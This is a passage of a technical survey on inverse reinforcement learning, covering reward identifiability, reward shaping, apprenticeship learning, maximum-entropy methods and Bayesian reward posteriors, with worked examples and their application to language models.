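# Inverse reinforcement learning for language-model alignment: from apprenticeship learning and MAP inference to approximate variational methods

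## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximises it. This works well for a game with a score but badly for driving, the example in The Gradient's 2018 introduction to IRL, *Learning from humans*. A hand-written reward for driving would need an exhaustive list of what good drivers do and a weight for each item, down to how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recordings of good drivers are much easier to obtain.

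Developers of language models face a similar problem. They can collect good answers to prompts, but nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good. Researchers built the early IRL methods for small simulated worlds and robots, and have since applied them to language models, both to train the models and to check what a trained model optimises.

In all of this work, many rewards, some of them absurd, explain the same behaviour equally well. A method may return a single reward, a probability distribution over rewards, or an approximation to that distribution, and the choice affects what anyone can safely do with the result.

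### Reward, policy and value

Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

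For example, a cart can be in a corridor or at a charging dock, and it has two actions, *stay* and *move*. Both actions always work. The cart earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the dock and 0 for each step it begins in the corridor, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The best policy is to move to the dock and then stay there.

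The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. A cart that stays at the dock earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From the corridor it earns nothing on the first step and then arrives at the dock, so the corridor has value $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. Waiting in the corridor for one step has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, against 9 for moving at once. Leaving the dock has a Q-value of $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, against 10 for staying. The policy is optimal because no such deviation does better.

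### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, proposed reversing this calculation. As quoted by Choi and Kim (2011) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of the physical environment, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and measurements of its behaviour over time and "in a variety of circumstances", a condition that turned out to be important.

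Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its usual mathematical form. The observer knows the MDP except for its reward, and also knows the expert's policy $\pi$ or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories. The task is to find a reward $R$ under which $\pi$ is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to use this to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, optimises. They wanted the reward and not just the policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

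Their central result is a test for candidate rewards. The policy $\pi$ is optimal under $R$ if and only if

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The values under $\pi$ solve a system of linear equations, $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi$, so the test becomes a set of linear inequalities in the reward itself. In Choi and Kim's notation, every action $a$ must satisfy

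$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma\,(T_\pi - T_a)(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi \succeq 0.$$

Here $R_\pi$ lists the reward in each state for following the policy, and $R_a$ lists the reward for taking action $a$ instead. The matrices $T_\pi$ and $T_a$ contain the corresponding transition probabilities, and $\succeq$ means the inequality holds in every state.

Suppose the cart's reward depends only on location, with $x$ for the corridor and $y$ for the dock. All the inequalities then reduce to $y \ge x$. The true reward $(0, 1)$ satisfies this, and so do $(0, 100)$, $(-5, -4)$ and $(3, 3)$. An observer who has seen the cart's entire policy has learned only that the dock is no worse than the corridor.

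The pair $(3,3)$ is an example of a constant reward, and any constant reward, including zero, fits all behaviour equally well, skilled or not. If every step earns the same constant $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so no action beats any other and the inequalities hold with equality whatever the expert did. In the formula, $R_\pi - R_a$ is zero. The remaining term is also zero, because the rows of $T_\pi$ and $T_a$ sum to one, so both tables leave a constant vector unchanged.

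Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that pass the test. They capped the size of the rewards, looked for the reward that separates the expert's action from the next best one by the widest margin, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. The resulting problem is a linear program, so it can be solved efficiently. Choi and Kim instead sum the margins over all alternative actions, because they found that using only the smallest margin may fail when several policies are optimal.

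In the cart example, with rewards limited to between $-1$ and $1$, the margins add up to $1.8\,(y-x)$. For any penalty weight below 1.8, the program returns $-1$ for the corridor and $+1$ for the dock. Above 1.8, it returns zero for both. No weight makes $(0,1)$, the reward that produced the behaviour, the unique solution. A cart trained on $(-1,+1)$ would still drive to the dock and stay there, so that reward is usable, but the data don't distinguish it from other rewards that fit.

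### Shaped rewards

Constants and changes of scale are easy to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described a less obvious family. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The optimal policy stays the same. For example, suppose the corridor in the cart problem has a potential of 0 and the dock has a potential of 10.

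| Location and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Corridor, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dock, move | 1 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

The original reward favours time spent at the dock, while the shaped reward gives the cart 9 for arriving, 0 for staying and −9 for leaving. Yet under both rewards, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other at each location. This is because the added terms cancel along any path, since each step adds $\gamma\Phi$ for the state it enters and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may change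 which policy is optimal.

None of this matters to an observer who only wants another cart for the same building. It matters if someone crosses the wires, so that in the corridor *move* leaves the cart where it is and *stay* drives it to the dock. With the true reward, a cart that replans presses *stay*, reaches the dock, and collects a value of 9. Suppose the planner instead uses the shaped reward, stored as a table by location and action. The table still lists *move* in the corridor at 9, so the cart presses it forever, for a calculated total of 90, and never reaches the dock. The 1999 theorem still holds because its shaping term uses the potential of the state the cart actually enters, whereas the table uses the state it would have entered under the old wiring.

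### What unlimited data can settle

So far the cart has always taken the best action, so its behaviour reveals only which action is best. An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more, because it errs more often when the actions differ little in value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$. Such an agent chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their Q-values (a later section covers this kind of model in detail). If the cart behaves this way with $\lambda = 1$ and the true reward $(0,1)$, it takes the better action about 71 per cent of the time. An observer who knows $\lambda$ and assumes that the reward depends only on location can then infer that $y - x = 1$, which narrows the candidates from a half-plane to a line. The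 observer needs to know $\lambda$ because doubling both the reward and $\lambda$ produces identical behaviour.

Allow the reward to depend on the action too, and the ambiguity returns. Cao and colleagues proved that for any strictly positive policy $\pi$, and *any* function $v$ on the states, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s').$$

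The policy determines the first term but not $v$. Counting gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ remain free. The cart's reward has four entries, and behaviour determines two of them. The ambiguity arises because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow.

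Russell's variety of circumstances separates them. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to a constant if the observer sees agents with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities. For the cart, any two different discount factors are enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the same reward into identical shaped rewards. In practice, the observer has only estimates of both policies, so recovering $v$ means solving linear equations with noisy inputs. Cao and colleagues warn that the solution is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, which they would not be if the two environments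 were nearly identical.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a more hopeful result for randomness-seeking agents that act for a fixed number of steps in worlds without chance. For these agents, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the relative frequencies of two trajectories from the same start give the difference between their total rewards. If every state-action pair can be reached from every other and the agent acts for enough steps, the reward of each single action can also be recovered if and only if the lengths of the loops in the world have no common divisor greater than one. One state where the agent can stay in place is enough, because staying is a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build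 a maze where the mouse can sit still.

The cart can stay put at both locations, so it passes this test, although the counting argument left it with two free numbers. The results do not conflict. On the last step before a deadline, the cart's choice depends only on immediate reward, as if its discount factor were zero. With the true reward, it picks at random on that step and takes the better action about 71 per cent of the time on every earlier step. Comparing the last step with an earlier one therefore gives the same kind of information as comparing two discount factors. Random transitions can also remove all information about the reward from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an MDP in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state carries a higher reward than the rest, but the agent cannot steer towards it and so acts at random, as it would if all the states had the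 same reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put such results into one framework. For each source of data they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data untouched, and for each use of the reward they ask which changes would leave the outcome untouched. Ambiguity does no harm when every change of the first kind is also of the second. Demonstrations from an optimal expert pass this check if the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment and the expert shows every optimal action in every state. Demonstrations from a noisy expert of the exponential kind fix more: they leave open potential shaping, plus any reshuffling of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that preserves its average. (Comparisons between pairs of trajectories have their own gaps, which a later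 section takes up.)

An inferred reward can fail in a new environment. When rewards may depend on the state that an action leads to, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any value, on average, wherever the new environment's transitions differ. In the crossed-wires example, pressing *move* in the corridor and remaining there never happened in training, so nothing constrains its reward. These are also best-case results, because they assume unlimited data and an expert who follows the assumed model exactly, which Skalse and colleagues note people seldom do.

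### Text generation as a decision process

Applying these ideas to a language model requires defining the states and actions. Two conventions are widely used, and *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, presents both.

In the token-level version, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the policy is the language model. The transition appends the chosen token to the state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses a common form of the reward, which is undiscounted and is zero for every token except the marker that ends the response, where it equals the score of the complete response.

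In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit problem.

The convention determines what we can infer from demonstrations. If the whole response is one step, there is no next state, and Cao and colleagues' formula reduces to $f(x,y) = \lambda \log \pi(y\mid x) + v(x)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Because $v(x)$ can take any value for each prompt, demonstrations determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

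When rewards are assigned to individual tokens, behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every partial response. Text generation from a fixed prompt has deterministic transitions and a single starting point, so by the theorem of Kim and colleagues, behaviour determines how the total rewards of complete responses differ. It does not determine how a total is divided among the tokens. For example, if a two-token answer has a total reward of 6, the first token may earn 6 and the second 0, or the first 0 and the second 6. The token probabilities are the same in both cases, provided that the rewards of every other continuation of the first token shift by the same amount. Loops resolve this ambiguity in the mouse maze, but text generation has none, because each new token makes the text longer and the model never returns to an earlier state. Any method that reports a reward for every token therefore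 assumes a particular split, such as placing the whole reward on the end marker.

Appending a token has the same effect in training and in use, so the problem of actions changing their effects does not directly arise when a model writes a single reply. Unfamiliar prompts are a more immediate risk. The demonstrations never reached these states, so the data do not determine the reward there, and the learned values depend on how the method happens to generalise. The theorems also assume that the full distribution of answers to each prompt is known, but real demonstration sets typically contain only one or a few written answers per prompt.

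### What a method can do about it

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped trying to recover the true reward. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose average totals of certain features match the expert's, and it guarantees performance close to the expert's as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. This guarantee is usually enough if the learner will work in the same environment, but it does not cover a changed one.

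Other methods pick one reward by a stated preference, as the linear program does with its margins and penalties. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative from the set of rewards that fit and bounds the error of estimating it from finite data. If some chosen policy is required to have an expected reward of zero in every state, only one reward remains, a condition that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites from van der Laan and colleagues. The simplest choice is to set $v$ to zero, which makes the reward of an action its log-probability times $\lambda$. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect assume a constant $v$, and so treat the demonstrator as someone who never looks ahead. Any of these choices yields a definite reward that a training algorithm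 can optimise, but none of them is evidence about what the demonstrator valued.

The remaining option is to keep all the candidates and weight them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, the reward posterior. The ambiguity remains, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour fit the data equally well, and no number of demonstrations changes their relative probability from what it was in the prior. For the noisy cart with rewards by location, the posterior would concentrate on the line $y - x = 1$ but keep the shape of the prior along it. Unlike a single point on the line, the posterior shows that the data determine the difference between the dock and corridor rewards but not their overall level.

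## Apprenticeship learning: matching what the expert achieves

To match the expert's performance without identifying the true reward, Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can at least list what might matter in a task. For driving, the list might include being in the right-hand lane, being off the road, and having just hit another car.

### Feature expectations

Each state $s$ has a vector $\phi(s)$ of $k$ features, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The designer knows the features but not the weights. Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is linear too:

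$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^*(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] = w^*\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average.

Suppose the cart from the previous section can drive from the corridor to either the charging dock or a loading bay, and each location has one feature for being there. The discount factor is still 0.9. A cart that drives to the dock and stays there collects $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ of the dock feature and none of the bay feature, so its feature expectations are $(9,0)$. Driving to the bay and staying there gives $(0,9)$, and waiting in the corridor gives $(0,0)$. The expert goes to the dock on two of every three trips and to the bay on the other, which gives $\mu_E = (6,3)$.

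If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The bound covers every reward in the class, including the true one, so a learner that matches the features does not need to identify $w^*$.

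The limit on the length of $w^*$ assumes that the designer has scaled the features correctly, as Neu and Szepesvári (2007) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. If the designer records collisions on a scale a hundred times too small, the true weight on that feature is a hundred times larger, and a gap of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the true return by $100\varepsilon$. When no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, Abbeel and Ng's learner loses an additional amount proportional to the largest approximation error in any state.

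### The max-margin loop

Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: $t = \max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\min_j\, w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$.
3. Stop if $t \le \varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

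Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap.

Suppose the cart's first policy is to wait in the corridor. The expert beats it by the widest margin, 6.71, when the weights point in the direction $(6,3)$, and the best policy for those weights drives to the dock. Over these two policies together, the expert's widest margin is 3, at weights $(0,1)$. These weights reward only the bay, so the best policy for them drives there. No weights now give the expert a positive margin over all three policies, so the loop stops.

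The algorithm outputs a set of policies. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies does as well as the expert to within $\varepsilon$, but which one depends on the weights. If only the dock matters, the dock policy earns 9, the expert earns 6 and the bay policy earns 0. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one, and they show that $k+1$ of them are always enough. Alternatively, a second optimisation finds the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. For the cart, this mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each trip, choosing the dock policy with probability 2/3 and the bay policy with probability 1/3.

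None of the weights found during learning has to be the expert's reward. An expert who divides trips between the dock and the bay is optimal only if the two are worth the same, and neither set of weights in the example gives them equal value. The mixture still earns exactly what the expert earns under any weights.

### The projection variant, with numbers

The second algorithm needs no support vector machine. It keeps a single running point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the direction from that point to the expert as the weights, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. After finding the best policy for $w$, with feature expectations $\mu$, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the closest point to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$:

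$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \alpha(\mu-\bar\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu-\bar\mu)}.$$

| Step | Weights $w$ | Best policy | New $\bar\mu$ | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | wait | (0, 0) | 6.71 |
| 1 | (6, 3) | dock | (6, 0) | 3.00 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | bay | (4.62, 2.08) | 1.66 |
| 3 | (1.38, 0.92) | dock | (5.39, 1.71) | 1.43 |

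In step 2, for example, the line runs from $(6,0)$ to $(0,9)$, so $\alpha = 27/117 \approx 0.23$.

Progress slows because the mixture still includes the starting policy. After step 3, the cart waits in the corridor on 21 per cent of trips, which the expert never does, and each further step only dilutes that share. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the projection variant as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function. They therefore added "away steps", a standard remedy that takes weight directly off a policy that doesn't belong in the mixture. With away steps, the number of iterations grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, although the rate depends on the geometry of the achievable feature expectations, which Zahavy and colleagues could not bound in terms of the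 MDP. The modified version converged clearly faster in their small gridworld and driving simulator. Even the original projection variant isn't always slower than the max-margin loop, and it did slightly better in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld.

### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both algorithms stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

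iterations. Each iteration requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so this is the main computing cost. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of features doubles the bound and halving the tolerance quadruples it. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent looks about ten times as far ahead, multiplies the bound by 100 for the same $\varepsilon$. The tolerance is expensive because the proof guarantees only that each iteration shrinks the distance by a factor of $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$, which is close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm using known results on Frank–Wolfe.

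The second theorem covers the demonstrations, which a learner needs in order to estimate $\mu_E$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's return is no more than $\varepsilon$ below the expert's if the number of recorded trajectories is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Higher confidence requires few extra trajectories, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. Neither theorem depends on the number of states, because the learner estimates $k$ averages rather than an action for every state. The constants are still large. With 64 features, 95 per cent confidence, and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible return, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories.

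### Gridworld and driving experiments

Far fewer were enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions, each with its own feature and a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward. An agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its moves failed and sent it somewhere at random. They compared their method with three ways of copying the expert directly. The first repeated the expert's action in any state where the expert had been seen and acted randomly elsewhere. The second always took the expert's most common action in each region, and the third chose actions at random with the frequencies the expert had shown in that region.

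The apprenticeship method came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, while state-by-state copying needed many more. The regional rules did better than state-by-state copying at first but never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region cannot express a good route. The set-up favoured the apprenticeship method, which had an exact model of the grid and features that could express the true reward perfectly. The method was also scored on the best policy in the set it returned. Choosing that policy requires the true reward, which a real user would not have.

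In the driving experiment there was no true reward at all. One of the authors drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The algorithm had 15 features, for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 iterations, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection. They judged that it reproduced the style in every case, but they reported no baselines. The collision feature shows how close the match was:

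| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid cars) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hit cars) | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.009 |

The last two demonstrators collided equally often, one on purpose and the other out of indifference. The learned collision weight is large for the first and close to zero for the second, whose weight on the middle lane is 0.81. So the weights can be informative, even though the theory guarantees nothing about them.

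### Doing better than the expert

Matching features also means matching the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1, and the apprentice plays a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable weights:

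$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a mixture of policies. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert.

Suppose the cart's expert wastes every second trip waiting in the corridor, so that $\mu_E = (3, 1.5)$. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms would match these totals. In the game, the apprentice can reach $(5.25, 3.75)$, which scores 2.25 higher under any permitted weights.

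Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of iterations grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ in the earlier bound.

Their driving simulator had features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The projection algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. Their own algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It drove the same way without demonstrations, so the improvement over this demonstrator came from the designer's knowledge of which features are good. If the designer is unsure whether each feature is good or bad and adds a negated copy of every feature,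 $v^*$ drops to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

### The reward as a classifier

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, published on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's loop as a contest between two programs. One learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other searches for behaviour that the first will classify as the expert's. On this reading, the "reward" in step 2 is the classifier's score. The classifier has to train against all the learner's past policies, because training against only the latest one could make the two programs cycle without converging.

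This reading shows what can go wrong when the learner can't find the best policy for some weights, a case the theorems exclude by assumption. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects stars as human. A learner trained against that classifier will chase stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano's remedy, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to adapt too, by doing the task in a way the classifier can't distinguish from the learner's, which here means not collecting stars.

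A linear classifier also misses any difference that the features do not record. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) uses a neural network as the classifier, so in principle the learner can imitate the expert exactly. A later section covers adversarial imitation for text.

### Maximum entropy: from matching to a likelihood

Many different behaviours can match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method accepts any of them. Suppose the cart makes one round a day and may visit the dock, the bay, both or neither, and the expert visits the dock on 60 per cent of days and the bay on 30 per cent. A learner could match this by visiting only the dock on 60 per cent of days and only the bay on another 30 per cent, or by visiting both on 30 per cent of days and only the dock on another 30 per cent.

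Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the features and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. In a world without chance, this distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along path $\zeta$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$. For the cart, the two visits become independent: both on 18 per cent of days, the dock alone on 42, the bay alone on 12 and neither on 28. The weights are 0.41 for the dock and −0.85 for the bay.

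Finding the highest-entropy distribution is equivalent to choosing the $\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta,$$

the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. With both weights at zero, the cart would visit each place on half of all days, so the gradient is $(0.1, -0.2)$: the dock weight should rise and the bay weight should fall. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the features match and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. For a reward that is not linear in the features, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula with the gradient of the reward in place of the feature totals.

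The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. A backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply each path's weight by its transition probabilities, which they justify by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye later derived this formula without that assumption in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They also showed that the published algorithms computed the gradient only approximately, and that an exact version recovered rewards better.

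Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, discarding some 30 per cent as too short, cyclic or noisy. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
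|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's matched distance is only about one percentage point higher than the next-best model's. The gap in log-probability is larger, and means that the maximum-entropy model gave a typical real route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

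The action-based model, which Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its optimal Q-value. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives the two first roads equal probability, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the action-based model therefore penalises routes with many branches, and that its most probable behaviour need not have the highest reward.

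Applying the method to text removes the problem of chance but makes the backward pass infeasible, because every partial response is a separate state. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) matches features by sampling instead. For each prompt, a language model writes several continuations. A frozen copy of the model processes these and the reference answer, and its internal activations serve as the features. A continuation earns more reward the closer its features are to the reference's, and less the more it resembles the other samples. Jelassi and colleagues show that, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the optimum is the original model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the features. This is again the maximum-entropy form, although their experiments leave out the penalty.

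On coding and translation tasks, this training gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning and matched reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It also led to better prediction of held-out text than either method, even though supervised fine-tuning optimises for this directly. However, the reward needs a reference answer, so it can't score responses to a new prompt as a reward model does.

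Ziebart and colleagues' method returns one set of weights, but its likelihood also measures how strongly the data favour those weights over others. If the cart's expert visits the dock on 6 days out of 10, the best dock weight is 0.41, but the data are 82 per cent as probable under a weight of zero as under the best weight. With 600 visits in 1,000 days, the best weight is still 0.41, but a weight of zero makes the data hundreds of millions of times less probable than the best weight does.

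## A distribution over rewards, and how to sample it

Ramachandran and Amir get the reward posterior by multiplying the likelihood of the demonstrations by a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing the expert act. They assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so they treat each recorded action as separate evidence.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

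The likelihood is the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised for its treatment of branching routes. For a set of demonstrations $D$, made up of states and the actions taken in them,

$$p(D\mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the optimal policy for $R$. The number $\beta$ expresses confidence in the expert. At $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert almost always picks the best action. Bayes' rule then gives

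$$p(R\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}.$$

For the cart with a corridor and a dock, the gap between the two Q-values is $0.9\,(y-x)$ at both locations, where $x$ is the corridor reward and $y$ the dock reward. The probability of the action that leads to the dock or stays there is therefore $1/(1+e^{-0.9\beta(y-x)})$. Suppose each reward can be $-1$, 0 or 1, all nine combinations are equally likely beforehand, and $\beta = 1$. An observer sees four actions towards the dock and one away from it.

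| Reward (corridor, dock) | Probability of the five actions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0.0769 | 23.4% |
| (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each | 0.0738 | 22.5% |
| (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), each | 0.0313 | 9.5% |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1), each | 0.0050 | 1.5% |
| (1, −1) | 0.0003 | 0.1% |

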